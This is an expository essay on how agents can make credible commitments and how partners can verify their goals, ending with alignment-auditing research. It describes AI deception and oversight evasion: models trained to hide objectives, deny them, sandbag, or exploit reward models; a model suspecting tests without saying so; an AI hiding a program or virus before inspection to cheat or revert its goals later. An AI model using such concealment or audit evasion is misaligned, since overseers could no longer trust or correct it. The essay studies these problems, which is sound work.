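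Gauthier's answer to the problem of detection was that people should get better at it. According to Esmaeili, Gauthier thought that constraint may look irrational to someone who has neglected the ability to tell sincere people from insincere ones, but that the neglect was irrational, not the constraint. Better detection raises p and lowers q, but it also gives cheats a reason to improve their disguises, and the formula doesn't determine which side will improve faster.

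*Translucent Players* (2016) presents a related model that keeps the agents' goals fixed but lets others notice what they are about to do. A player thinking of defecting believes that the other player will find out with probability α and defect in response, and will otherwise cooperate with probability β. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, then it is rational only if αβb is greater than c. For example, when b is 5 and c is 2, a player who is 80% sure of the other's cooperation must think its own defection would be noticed more than half the time. This can support a swap, where both act at once. It is less useful for the machine deal, because a promisor can wait until the partner has paid before deciding to cheat, so the partner has no intention to notice before paying.

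### When checking costs something

Even a partner with a reliable test may not use it every time. The economist Robert Frank built this into his account of why people have consciences. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) starts with the example of blushing. A blush may expose a lie, which is embarrassing at the time, but someone known to blush gets opportunities that depend on trust. In Frank's model, tastes develop according to how well they help people commit to conduct that will later seem unattractive. People with such tastes also need to find each other. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, note that Frank's agents deal with each partner only once, so a conscience is not merely a long-sighted concern for reputation.

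Frank developed the point about the effort of checking in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Honest people can examine possible partners closely, but they won't bother if nearly everyone is honest. Mimics then do well and become more common until examining people is worth the effort again, so honest people and mimics coexist.

In the promise game, suppose a perfect inspection lowers the partner's payoff by 0.1, a share r of promisors are honest, and the rest are mimics. The partner averages 3r if it pays everyone without inspecting, and 3r + (1 − r) − 0.1 if it inspects everyone and refuses the mimics. Inspecting is better only when more than 10% of promisors are mimics. If partners inspect half the time, a mimic is equally likely to get 5 or 1, so it averages 3, the same as an honest promisor. So the population can balance with 90% of promisors honest and partners inspecting half of them.

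At that balance the partner averages 2.7. Free inspection would drive out the mimics and raise its average to 3, so a cost of 0.1 per inspection lowers the average by 0.3. The balance shifts as the cost rises, and at 0.5 per inspection, half the promisors are mimics and the partner averages only 1.5. If the cost is above two-thirds, inspecting is never the partner's best option, and this kind of trust breaks down.

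### Goals that spread by selection

Frank's approach belongs to a body of work on how preferences evolve. Agents act on their preferences, their actions determine their material success, and the preferences of successful agents spread. Material success corresponds to a promisor's original goal.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, studied randomly paired agents who see each other's preferences always, never, or with some probability in between. If agents always see them, a stable outcome must be efficient. If they never do, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, so in the swap both sides withhold. For outcomes without randomising, these results mostly still hold when observability is close to full or close to zero, except that some inefficient outcomes that are stable at zero can become unstable with any observability, however small.

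The swap shows how a little observability can let cooperation spread. Suppose everyone withholds and gets 1. A few newcomers arrive who also withhold, except that they ship when they recognise another newcomer. When two newcomers meet, each has an independent 10% chance of recognising the other. Both do so 1% of the time and get 3 each. Only one does so 18% of the time, in which case that one gets 0 and the other gets 5, an average of 2.5. Otherwise both get 1. Newcomers therefore average 1.29 with each other and still get 1 against the natives, as everyone else does, so they slowly take over. Biologists and economists call this a secret handshake.

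The handshake can start cooperation even if the signal arrives at only one meeting in ten, but it depends on the signal never being wrong. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo 2017) shows that when signals are almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria are stable, no matter how often the signals arrive. (An equilibrium is strict if anyone who departs from it alone does worse.) Suppose the newcomers get a signal at every meeting, but it is right only 51% of the time. While they are rare, they nearly always meet natives, whom they mistake for newcomers 49% of the time. Each time they do, they ship the pump and get 0 instead of 1, so their average falls to about 0.51 and they die out.

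Newcomers also need a more complex strategy than the natives, because they have to treat their own kind differently from other agents. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that this can be enough to stop them if complexity lowers an agent's success. The same paper finds the opposite effect when agents play many different games and are penalized for every rule that applies to only one of them. In its simulations, a large enough penalty led populations back to a single general goal that takes others' interests into account. A general goal of honouring commitments would have the same advantage over a separate rule for every kind of deal.

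In some games, others can see the goal much less reliably than in the promise game and it will still work. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that in almost every game of a broad class, an agent benefits from some distortion of its goals if others can see the distortion. A slight distortion moves the agent only slightly away from its best action, which barely lowers its payoff, but the response of others can raise its payoff much more. In the earlier example of two firms, suppose the owner gives the manager a bonus of 0.3 per unit instead of 3. This costs the owner about 0.02 if the rival doesn't react, and gains the owner about 0.38 if the rival does. So even a small chance that the rival will notice makes some tiny bonus worthwhile.

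Heifetz and colleagues' theorem covers games in which players can adjust their actions by small amounts. But the promisor has only two choices once the partner has paid, so a small breach penalty achieves nothing. The theorem also assumes that goals are perfectly visible. Heifetz and colleagues extend it to noisy observation only through an example, because the general case has too many equilibria to compare.

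Unlike all these agents, whose goals are selected for them, a promisor that edits its own goals can foresee how partners will respond to a goal before choosing it. It can move directly to a goal that evolution would reach only through a series of lucky accidents. It can also arrange for others to adopt the goal at the same time, which would carry a population past Gauthier's 43% in one step.

But an agent that chooses its goals, and knows what sign its partners look for, can also try to fake that sign on purpose. In evolution, a mimic appears only when a mutation happens to produce the sign without the disposition behind it. Evolutionary results that rely on a rare but conclusive sign are therefore less reassuring for agents that design themselves.

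Wang and Wu describe how cooperative types can prosper even when nobody can see preferences directly. Agents choose their partners using visible labels, and what a label means depends on who carries it. The successful type values only dealings with its own type, and in those it wants the largest joint payoff. It will leave a bad match to look for its own type because, given its preferences, it loses nothing if another type joins the new match. A type that puts efficiency first and its own gain second holds back for fear of being exploited, and can do worse as a result. In every stable outcome, the successful type trades efficiently within its label and does at least as well as any other type.

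A machine-builder with that goal would lose business, because it would have no interest in other kinds of customers. It wants a goal that lets strangers rely on it.

### Whether slight noise destroys commitment

Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell 1995) kept the first assumption but relaxed the second, and found that even slight noise in the observation removes the first mover's advantage. This result raises doubt about whether a very good test should make honesty worthwhile, as the thresholds above suggest.

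His reasoning carries over to the promise game if adopting the goal counts as the first move. Suppose a test correctly identifies honest promisors and mimics 99% of the time. A partner that expects every promisor to be honest will attribute any failed test to the 1% error rate and pay anyway. But if the partner pays whatever the result, the promisor does better by faking, so it can't be an equilibrium for every promisor to be honest. If neither side randomises, the only remaining equilibrium is one in which no promisor is honest and no partner pays, because the partner attributes even a pass to error.

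Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has such an equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation. The promise game also has one, in which the partner always pays a promisor who passes and sometimes pays one who fails. Just enough promisors are mimics to leave the partner unsure whether to pay after a failure.

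| Honest promisor passes | Mimic passes | Share of honest promisors | Partner pays after a failure | Promisor's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 98% | 49% of the time | 2.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 78% | 23% of the time | 2.85 |

The promisor gets almost the full 3 with the better test and a little less with the weaker one, where about a fifth of promisors are mimics. If the pass rates are 0.9 and 0.5, no such balance exists, because promisors do better by faking even when the partner refuses everyone who fails.

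It is less clear whether agents would settle into such a balance. Schlag and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage*, tested Bagwell's example in a wide variety of models of learning and evolution, almost all of which allowed the outcome in which the first mover has no advantage. Their result covers only his example, but the promise game also has an equilibrium in which the promisor gains no advantage by committing. If partners never pay, a promisor gains nothing by adopting the goal, and if no promisor has adopted it, partners are right not to pay.

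If looking at the first move slightly lowers a follower's payoff, commitment can fail just as it can with noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, this small loss leaves players with exactly the payoffs they would get if the first move were invisible. A follower that already knows what to expect won't accept the loss to look, and a leader that nobody is watching has no reason to keep its commitment. The promise game has the same bad equilibrium, but it also has the one in which partners inspect half the time. The promisor still gets 3 in that equilibrium, because some mimics remain and partners therefore have a reason to inspect.

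Bagwell's argument also depends on honest agents sometimes failing the test. If they never do, only a mimic can fail, and the partner should refuse anyone who fails, however much it trusted promisors beforehand. All promisors can then be honest in equilibrium, as long as mimics pass less than half the time. This is the case the section began with, where the partner trusts unless it sees that the goal is missing. A test that no honest agent can fail is more useful than its overall accuracy implies, even if it misses many mimics.

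The same difficulty arises when an owner acts through a delegate. The earlier results on delegation assumed that everyone could read the delegate's contract. Michael Katz's *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) analyzes contracts that outsiders can't read. If the owner can get a delegate to do whatever the owner wants at no extra cost, the game has the same equilibria as it would without delegation. In the machine deal, the partner would assume that the promisor had secretly paid its manager to keep the money.

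Katz also found exceptions, which come from problems between owner and delegate. For instance, an owner may have to protect a risk-averse manager from bad results, and this changes how the manager competes. A rival who knows about the problem can work out roughly what the contract must contain without reading it. An agent's goals might become credible in a similar way if its circumstances gave it no good reason to have any others, but a promisor that can gain 2 by faking has such a reason.

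### How well people spot a cooperator

In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Frank and two psychologists, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, tested whether people can tell who will cooperate. Strangers met in groups of three and talked for up to half an hour. Each then privately played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted what each would do. Players cooperated about 74% of the time. Their predictions of cooperation were right about 81% of the time and their predictions of defection about 57%. Random guessing would have been right 74% of the time for cooperation and 26% for defection, so people did learn something from the conversation.

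These figures imply that about 89% of cooperators and 60% of defectors were predicted to cooperate. The ratio of these rates is about 1.5, below the 2 that the promise game requires. At these rates, an honest promisor would get an average payoff of 2.8 and a mimic 3.4. The predictions also would not have changed a partner's decision, because even players predicted to defect cooperated about 43% of the time, and a partner in the promise game should pay whenever the chance of cooperation is above one-third.

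The result has held up reasonably well. In *We Can See Inside* (2016), Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay reported three new studies of this kind and reanalysed the data from all the replications they knew of. Across these studies, people predicted each other's choices better than chance after a short meeting, even though they knew the game was coming and had a reason to deceive. Part of their success may come from what they agree during the conversation rather than from an ability to read lasting dispositions. Two players who have just promised to cooperate may each predict that the other will, and cooperate for that reason.

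People do worse when they have only a statement to judge. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of studies in which more than 24,000 participants tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment. The participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They accepted 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies. If a promisor could pass the partner's test by making a convincing statement about its goals, it would average 2.2 by being honest and 3.1 by lying.

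Appearance seems to reveal even less. In *Can People Detect the Trustworthiness of Strangers Based on Their Facial Appearance?* (2022), Bastian Jaeger and colleagues tested whether photographs help people judge who will repay their trust. In one study, 131 students decided whom to trust, and in another, 266 students predicted who would be trustworthy. Both groups had money at stake, but neither their decisions nor their predictions were related to how the people in the photographs had behaved.

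## Ways of checking what an agent's goals are

A person's face reveals little about their goals, but an artificial agent could let a partner examine its code, its training records and the computer it runs on. Some of this evidence bears on what the agent wants, while the rest shows only which program is running or how it was made.

The partner may not need to examine the agent. Leskelä separates approaches that depend on understanding an agent from automatic devices simple enough for outsiders to understand. Her examples include Soviet nuclear control systems that sensors alone could presumably trigger. In the machine deal, the partner could put its payment in a locked box that opens when a scale at its door registers the weight of a machine. The partner can inspect the box to learn exactly when it will open, whatever the builder wants.

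The builder could still deliver a crate of bricks instead of a good machine. Leskelä objects that such devices leave an intelligent agent free to arrange its surroundings so that it can cheat anyway. They also can't represent most worthwhile contracts, and they respond badly to events nobody planned for. For example, unusual weather has brought nuclear forces close to launching by mistake. A box that could tell a good machine from bricks would need some judgement, and the partner would then have to examine the box as well as the builder.

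### Reading and rewriting the code

Reading an agent's code gives the most direct evidence of its goal, if the goal is written there explicitly. Suppose the builder is a program, and one line of its code scores each outcome by the original goal and subtracts 3 for every breach. A partner that reads this line and the rest of the scoring rule learns both what the builder wants and how heavily it penalizes breaches.

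The partner still has to check how the rest of the program uses that line. Another routine determines what counts as a breach, and if it never reports one, the penalty never applies. The part that plans the builder's actions might also ignore the score in some circumstances. No procedure can answer such questions for every possible program, but a builder that wants others to trust it can write its program so that they are easy to answer.

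Leskelä thinks AI systems might redesign themselves for this reason. She describes a possible sequence in which early systems are superhuman in other areas but bad at making commitments, and their successors become good at it after rebuilding themselves to be easier to read. In the machine deal, the builder gains 2 by being trusted, so it could accept a redesign that lowered its payoff by less than 2 per deal. If the redesign slowed down everything else it did, the loss could be much larger.

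Some researchers who study how AI models work internally think that making a model easy to understand often sacrifices little performance. Many different models can do a given task about equally well, so some of them are probably easy to understand. Leskelä doubts that this holds for a general intelligence that has to compete with others. She is also sceptical about dividing an agent into small, readable modules, because the rest of the agent could use a trustworthy module deceptively. For example, an agent might have a clear module for keeping promises but an opaque one that decides which of its statements to treat as promises.

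### Letting someone else look

The builder may not want to show the partner its code, because the code could contain trade secrets and a full utility function would reveal the worst price the builder would accept. A trusted evaluator could instead read the code, report the goal and delete its copy. In the machine deal, the evaluator would only have to report whether the breach penalty exceeds the builder's gain from breach.

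Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, analyse a similar problem in the sale of information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but once the buyer has seen it, they have no reason to pay. Schlegel and Sun propose agents that can commit to forgetting what they have seen, with special hardware to enforce the deletion. An evaluator built this way could protect the builder's secrets, but its report would be only as good as its method of reading goals, and the partner, which never sees the code, couldn't catch the evaluator's mistakes.

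If agents are too complex for one another to understand, they could jointly pay for a much more powerful system, which Leskelä calls an arbitrator, to judge whether an agent's stated intentions are genuine. The arbitrator would not necessarily punish anyone who broke a promise. If several agents of similar ability built it together, each could be fairly confident that none of the others had secretly biased it.

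The arbitrator might need to be vastly more capable than the agents it examines. Leskelä points out that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and that after years of work researchers still can't explain most of how a worm with 302 neurons functions. She expects an arbitrator to rely partly on an agent's origins, its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. The arbitrator would also have to keep improving as the agents did.

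Checking an agent's goals has to cost less than the resulting trust is worth. The machine deal raises each side's payoff from 1 to 3, a total gain of 4, so neither side would want a check that cost the two of them more than 4 in total. Leskelä notes that the expense might be temporary, because agents might eventually settle most of their valuable agreements and then have less need for an arbitrator.

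Agents could check each other's goals with less effort by using trust that some of them already have. In Leskelä's example, agent A can trust B because they share many internal parts, and B can trust C because they share a history. A and C can then verify agreements through B. But B can vouch only for what it was able to see, and A has to consider whether C might have paid B to vouch for it. If A's judgment of B and B's judgment of C were each independently right 90% of the time, both would be right only 81% of the time.

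### What hardware and training records can prove

Even a perfect reading of the builder's code is useless if the builder runs a different program when the deal takes place. Hardware attestation addresses this. Certain chips can run a program in a protected area, where the computer's owner can't read or alter it, and produce cryptographic proof of which program is running there. According to Schlegel and Sun, attestation can also confirm an AI model's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. They cite a slowdown of at most 7% for language models on one recent type of chip.

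A valid proof shows that the partner is dealing with the program it inspected, but not what that program's goals are. A dishonest builder can prove that it is running its dishonest program. The protection is also imperfect. Attackers have extracted information from such chips by studying traces such as the timing of memory operations, and if they obtained the key that signs the proofs, they could forge proofs.

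A model's fingerprint may not identify the whole agent either. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that two instances of one model can behave differently because they have different users, memories and tools. They propose verifiable, revocable certificates for individual instances, which might state which tools an agent can use or how much autonomy it has. They also propose linking agents to people or companies that can be held responsible for them, so a partner would have somebody to sue even if it learned nothing about the agent's goals.

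One way to check an agent's goals is to inspect the records of its training. Leskelä suggests that a principal could train a delegate for one bargaining situation and let the other side see the details of the training. If the other side watched from the start, it would know which examples and rewards had shaped the delegate, but not necessarily what the delegate had learned from them. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) includes a case where narrow training produced broad misbehaviour that the data alone did not predict.

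Someone can also hide what training data teaches a model. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained nine models to answer harmful requests that were encrypted. The training material was harmless in the first stage and encrypted in the second, so a person who read all of it might have found nothing wrong.

### What past conduct shows

A partner that can't inspect the builder's goals directly can study its past behavior. If the builder once gave up a gain of 10 from breaking a promise, with no court or later customer to fear, its breach penalty was probably above 10. But such cases are rarely recorded, because when nobody would notice a breach, usually nobody would notice that the promise was kept either.

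Ordinary records of kept promises are easier to fake. Suppose a mimic would gain 0.2 by breaking each of ten promises. It could keep them all, giving up a total of 2, and then gain 50 by cheating in a later deal. Leskelä argues that when the stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later. If an agent becomes able to eliminate its rivals, it also has fewer future dealings to protect.

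The partner could test the builder by secretly tempting it with a breach that seems safe, but this works only if the builder doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The tool was used while Claude, Anthropic's model, was being tested for whether it would take destructive actions while writing code. 16% of the time, the tool's output suggested that Claude suspected a test, although Claude never wrote this down. In real use, the figure was below 1%. The tool doesn't measure suspicion precisely, but these results make good behaviour in a staged temptation less reassuring.

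### Arrangements made before the inspection

Suppose the builder starts a second program that has the builder's original goal, and gives it control of the builder's bank account. The builder then deletes its memory of doing so, sincerely adopts the goal of honouring its commitments, and invites the partner to inspect it. The partner finds a real goal with a large enough penalty, so it pays. The second program takes the money, and the builder can't buy the parts for the machine it now wants to make.

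This serves the original goal nearly as well as an ordinary breach would. The partner understood the builder's mind correctly but didn't check the builder's surroundings, where the trap was. Leskelä raises this problem for agents that rebuild themselves to be readable, since checking everything they might have changed beforehand would take a lot of work. She also thinks a rule that agents hide no relevant information about the world would be impossibly strict, because the smallest difference in what they know could matter.

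The partner can reduce the risk by inspecting the bank account and the workshop, or by buying the parts itself. The goal could also treat losses from the builder's own earlier arrangements as breaches. A builder with that goal would have a reason to search for traps before making a promise, though it might not find them all. Hardware attestation wouldn't help, since the program it vouches for would be the one the partner had approved. (An agent that changes its goal after the inspection poses a different problem.)

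### Goals that nobody wrote down

Most of these methods work best if the agent has an explicit goal that someone can find. Today's language models are neural networks, and their parameters don't include a line that specifies a goal or a breach penalty. The code that runs a model can be short and entirely readable, but someone who reads it may still be unable to tell whether the model will keep a promise.

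A model trained to conceal an aim may deny having it when asked. A model's written reasoning is not a dependable guide to its aims either, because it can leave out considerations that show up in the model's internal activity, as Anthropic found.

Researchers have therefore tested whether auditors can discover aims deliberately put into a model. In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and another group investigates the model without knowing what the first group did. The first group knows the answer, so it can score the investigation.

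Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an audit in 2025 on a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their errors. Reward models are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how a version of this model was trained. It was first trained on documents about an invented academic paper, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

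*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on access to the training data. A partner would often lack that access, and a promisor with something to hide would be especially unlikely to grant it.

Investigators did worse in a later audit, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which covered models that deliberately underperform on tests (sandbagging). Shenoy and colleagues report that none of the ten detection methods, some of which used the models' internals, reliably identified these models. But the paper itself warns against inferring a detection rate from its results, because the audit covered only ten models and had one investigating team, which couldn't repeat the exercise once it knew the answers.

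### Automated audits

AI auditors can repeat an investigation as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one auditor had found 7 of 10 behaviours implanted in test models. Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger benchmark of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic.

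The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. The auditor, another AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

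| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a tool that makes the model continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |

The best tool did its work without reading the models' internals. A second AI model wrote a wide range of openings, and the target continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The continuations often revealed material that the target had learned to withhold in conversation. The honesty tool hurt the audits because it made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

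Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Auditors using the text tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training, auditors succeeded in only 22.2% of runs across all the tools, and no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

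### What internal inspection adds

On the easiest group of models, the five tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% with conversation alone to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from demonstrations and received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points.

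Sometimes the auditor failed to use helpful evidence from its tools. One target cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. An internal tool picked up features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, a similar tool pointed the auditor to AI regulation, and the auditor identified the model's hidden hostility to regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 without the tool.

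Shenoy and colleagues trained models to report on themselves. They gave hundreds of copies of a model known behaviours, then trained a small set of additional parameters that made each copy describe its own. They report that adding these parameters to the AuditBench models raised the auditor's success rate to 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best tool for reading a model's internals. The lead over existing tools may be smaller than these figures suggest, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool.

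They also tried the method on a replica of the model from the 2025 audit. The replica disclosed 16 of the 52 biases with the added parameters and 2 without them. But its answers never mentioned that it was trying to please reward models. A partner could learn a lot about a promisor's habits this way without learning its goal.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success identifying the goal itself. Their tool, which Anthropic also used for its findings on suspected tests, uses two copies of a model. One copy describes part of the target's internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The researchers gave the tool to an AI auditor that was investigating the reward-pleasing model without access to its training data. Anthropic reports that the auditor found the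 underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other ways to read the model's internals.

The auditor typically asked for something like a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and then found descriptions that linked this to known biases of reward models. The tool helped the auditor connect the odd habits to a motive, but didn't help it find many more of them.

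This result depended on which stage of the model's processing the researchers trained the tool to read. When they trained it on a later stage, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The descriptions can also be wrong, and sometimes include details that appear nowhere in the text the model was reading. It is much harder to check a claim about a motive than a claim about the text.

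Access to training data also helped the auditors, but they did better when they could search only the data from the first phase, which contained the invented paper, than when they could search all of it. With all the data available, they tended to assume that the fault came from the later training and looked mainly there.

Kutsyk and Zieliński combined the two sources of evidence in a self-reporting method that uses both the model and its training data. It detected the hidden behaviour in all seven of their test models. Shenoy and colleagues' method missed some of these behaviours and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Kutsyk and Zieliński's method roughly halved the rate of such false reports. *WaXup* (2026) reports further gains on the AuditBench models from expanding the training set by averaging the parameters of several models.

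It isn't clear how well any of this applies to goals that arise in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises this doubt about tests on implanted behaviours in general. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that implanted behaviours may be easier to find, because brief, narrow training changes only a small part of a model. Shenoy and colleagues found some support for this. Their model admitted to a behaviour in 22% to 26% of responses when they added it after developing their method on the original model, but in only 8% to 10% when the behaviour had been there from the start.

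### How far a partner can rely on an audit

The partner in the machine deal can use such rates to judge how useful an audit is. Suppose, generously, that an audit never accuses an honest promisor and detects a mimic with probability v. Honesty is the better choice, by the same comparison as before, if the gain from breach is below 2v/(1 − v).

The table applies this to several of the reported rates. The last column gives the share of promisors that must be honest before the partner should pay one that passes the check.

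| Audit | Detection rate | Largest gain from breach it can deter | Honest share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best text tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 12.9 | 6% |
| Best text tool, all AuditBench models | 58.0% | 2.8 | 17% |
| Conversation only, all AuditBench models | 35.5% | 1.1 | 24% |
| Average over tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 0.6 | 28% |
| Descriptions of internal activity, reward-pleasing model | 15% | 0.4 | 30% |

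The gain from breach in the machine deal is 2, so only the first two audits would deter mimics. But a mimic would train itself in whatever way makes it hardest to audit, so the partner should give more weight to the 22.2% than to the averages over all models. At that rate, and with no other safeguard, a mimic in the machine deal would average 4.1, compared with 3 for an honest promisor.

The partner also has to consider false alarms, which the AuditBench success rates don't measure. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behavior, and the auditor always made ten guesses. It would presumably make ten guesses about an honest promisor too, and the partner would have to decide whether to believe any of them. If the audit wrongly rejected 20% of honest promisors, a detection rate of 58% would no longer be enough, because an honest promisor has to be more than twice as likely as a mimic to pass.

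Shenoy and colleagues give some idea of how common false alarms can be. When they applied their method to two of the models from the sandbagging audit, 33.0% of the responses described sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of the responses from AuditBench models that didn't sandbag. If a partner asked one question and refused any model whose answer described sandbagging, 84% of the innocent models and 67% of the guilty ones would pass. Asking many questions would separate the two groups better, if the partner knew what rate to expect from an innocent model.

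Repeating an audit helps less than it would if the runs were independent, because the auditor tends to find the same things each time. If every run had an independent 22.2% chance of success, three runs would detect a mimic 53% of the time. Using only conversation, the auditor identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but almost never found the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. A partner would do better to use different tools than to repeat the same one.

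A more basic problem is that these audits looked for something that shouldn't be there, while the partner needs evidence that the promisor has the adopted goal and that its penalty for breach is large enough. A promisor that has kept its original goal, with no such penalty, may have nothing hidden for auditors to find. None of the audits tried to measure how strongly a model held one aim relative to its others. A more relevant test would ask auditors to distinguish models trained to value their promises from models trained only to appear to value them.

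Until auditors can do that reliably, the partner should limit what a promisor could gain by passing the audit and then cheating. If the machine deal can be split into four equal stages, each paid for in advance, a mimic can gain at most 0.5, by delivering the first three parts and keeping the payment for the fourth. An audit that catches 22.2% of mimics and never rejects an honest promisor would then be just good enough to make honesty the better choice.

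## Whether the goal will last

An audit can only show what the promisor wants on the day of the audit. The machine is due a month later, and a promisor that has edited its goals once can presumably edit them again, so the partner needs a reason to expect that it won't.

Whether the goal will last depends partly on goal-content integrity, Bostrom's term for an agent's instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals. Before the promisor adopts the new goal, this reason counts against adopting it, and only the prospect of a deal outweighs it. Once the goal is adopted, the same reason protects it. Suppose the partner has paid, the breach penalty is 3, and the promisor could delete the penalty without any loss.

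| Promisor's choice after payment | By its original goal | By its present goals |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the penalty in place and build | 3 | 3 |
| Delete the penalty and keep the money | 5 | 2 |

Deleting the penalty and then keeping the money would serve the promisor's original goal better. But the promisor now judges that choice by its adopted goal, which includes the penalty. Keeping the money would still count as a breach under that goal, even if the promisor had stopped minding breaches by then, so it leaves the penalty in place.

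This works only if the promisor minds the breach itself. Someone who merely wanted to avoid feeling guilty could take a pill that prevented guilt, then keep the money. An artificial agent might likewise care only about an internal score that falls when it breaks its word, and it could tamper with the score to keep it from falling. Miller and colleagues discuss this tampering, known as wireheading. They think an agent that does it hasn't changed its final goal, because it wanted the score all along.

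Goal-content integrity is no stronger than the penalty for breach. If keeping the money became worth 10, the promisor would value deleting the goal and then breaching at 7, compared with 3 for building. Even a promisor that wants to protect its goal may not have the power to do so. A company that can retrain its AI system can remove the goal whatever the system wants, so the partner also needs to trust the company.

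The promisor's motive to protect its goal may be weaker than the partner would like. If the promisor loses the goal and breaks its word, the outcome is worth 2 instead of 3 by its present goals, so it loses 1, while the partner loses 3. To prevent a 10% chance of this, the promisor would give up at most 0.1 and the partner at most 0.3. With a penalty of 5, the promisor would also give up as much as 0.3. A penalty larger than needed to secure delivery is therefore useful, because it makes the promisor guard its goal more carefully.

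### Reversion arranged before the change

The promisor's original goal would be best served if the new goal were real during the inspection and disappeared after the payment. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI could arrange this by hiding a computer virus near its code before changing its utility function. The virus would later restore the old function. The reversion would have to be involuntary, because by then the AGI would not want its old goals back.

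A partner that examined only the goal would miss a hidden way to switch back, just as with the second program that the builder hid before its inspection. But the new goal would give the promisor a reason to look for the trap. Miller and colleagues tell a story about an AGI that originally wanted only paperclips and, after changing its goals, worries that its past self planted a way to switch back and then gave it false memories. It uses a lot of computing power searching for the virus and briefly considers destroying itself, but decides that the risk is too small to justify that. Miller and colleagues expect AGIs with many different goals to take similar precautions, and they point out that the resources these precautions use make changing goals less worthwhile. The search may also fail, since the past self knew how its successor would think and could choose a hiding place accordingly.

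A goal can also disappear by accident, and the risk grows with time. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that the promisor loses its goal, after which it will keep the money. The partner should pay only if its chance of getting the machine is above one-third, so it can accept a delivery date up to 21 months away.

### Two bargains that end in the opposite goal

An agent can also abandon its goal for good reasons. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. To make it binding, both change their utility functions to give paperclips and thumbtacks equal weight. A powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal.

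The paper gives no figures, but these show how the example works:

| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Alliance | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Alliance fights the third AGI | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Alliance adopts the third AGI's goal | 0 | 30 | 15 |

The paperclip maximiser joins the alliance because it expects 20 paperclips instead of 10. When the threat arrives, it judges by its new goal, under which giving in is worth 15 and fighting is worth 5, so it gives in. It now wants a universe without paperclips, although it made both changes of goal voluntarily and judged each one correctly by the goal it had at the time.

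To prevent this, Miller and colleagues suggest that whenever an AGI changes its goals, it should add a massive penalty for any later change that would leave it worse off by its original utility function. It would then accept only changes that were improvements by all its past utility functions. The former paperclip maximiser would refuse the third AGI's demand, since fighting leaves 5 paperclips and giving in leaves none.

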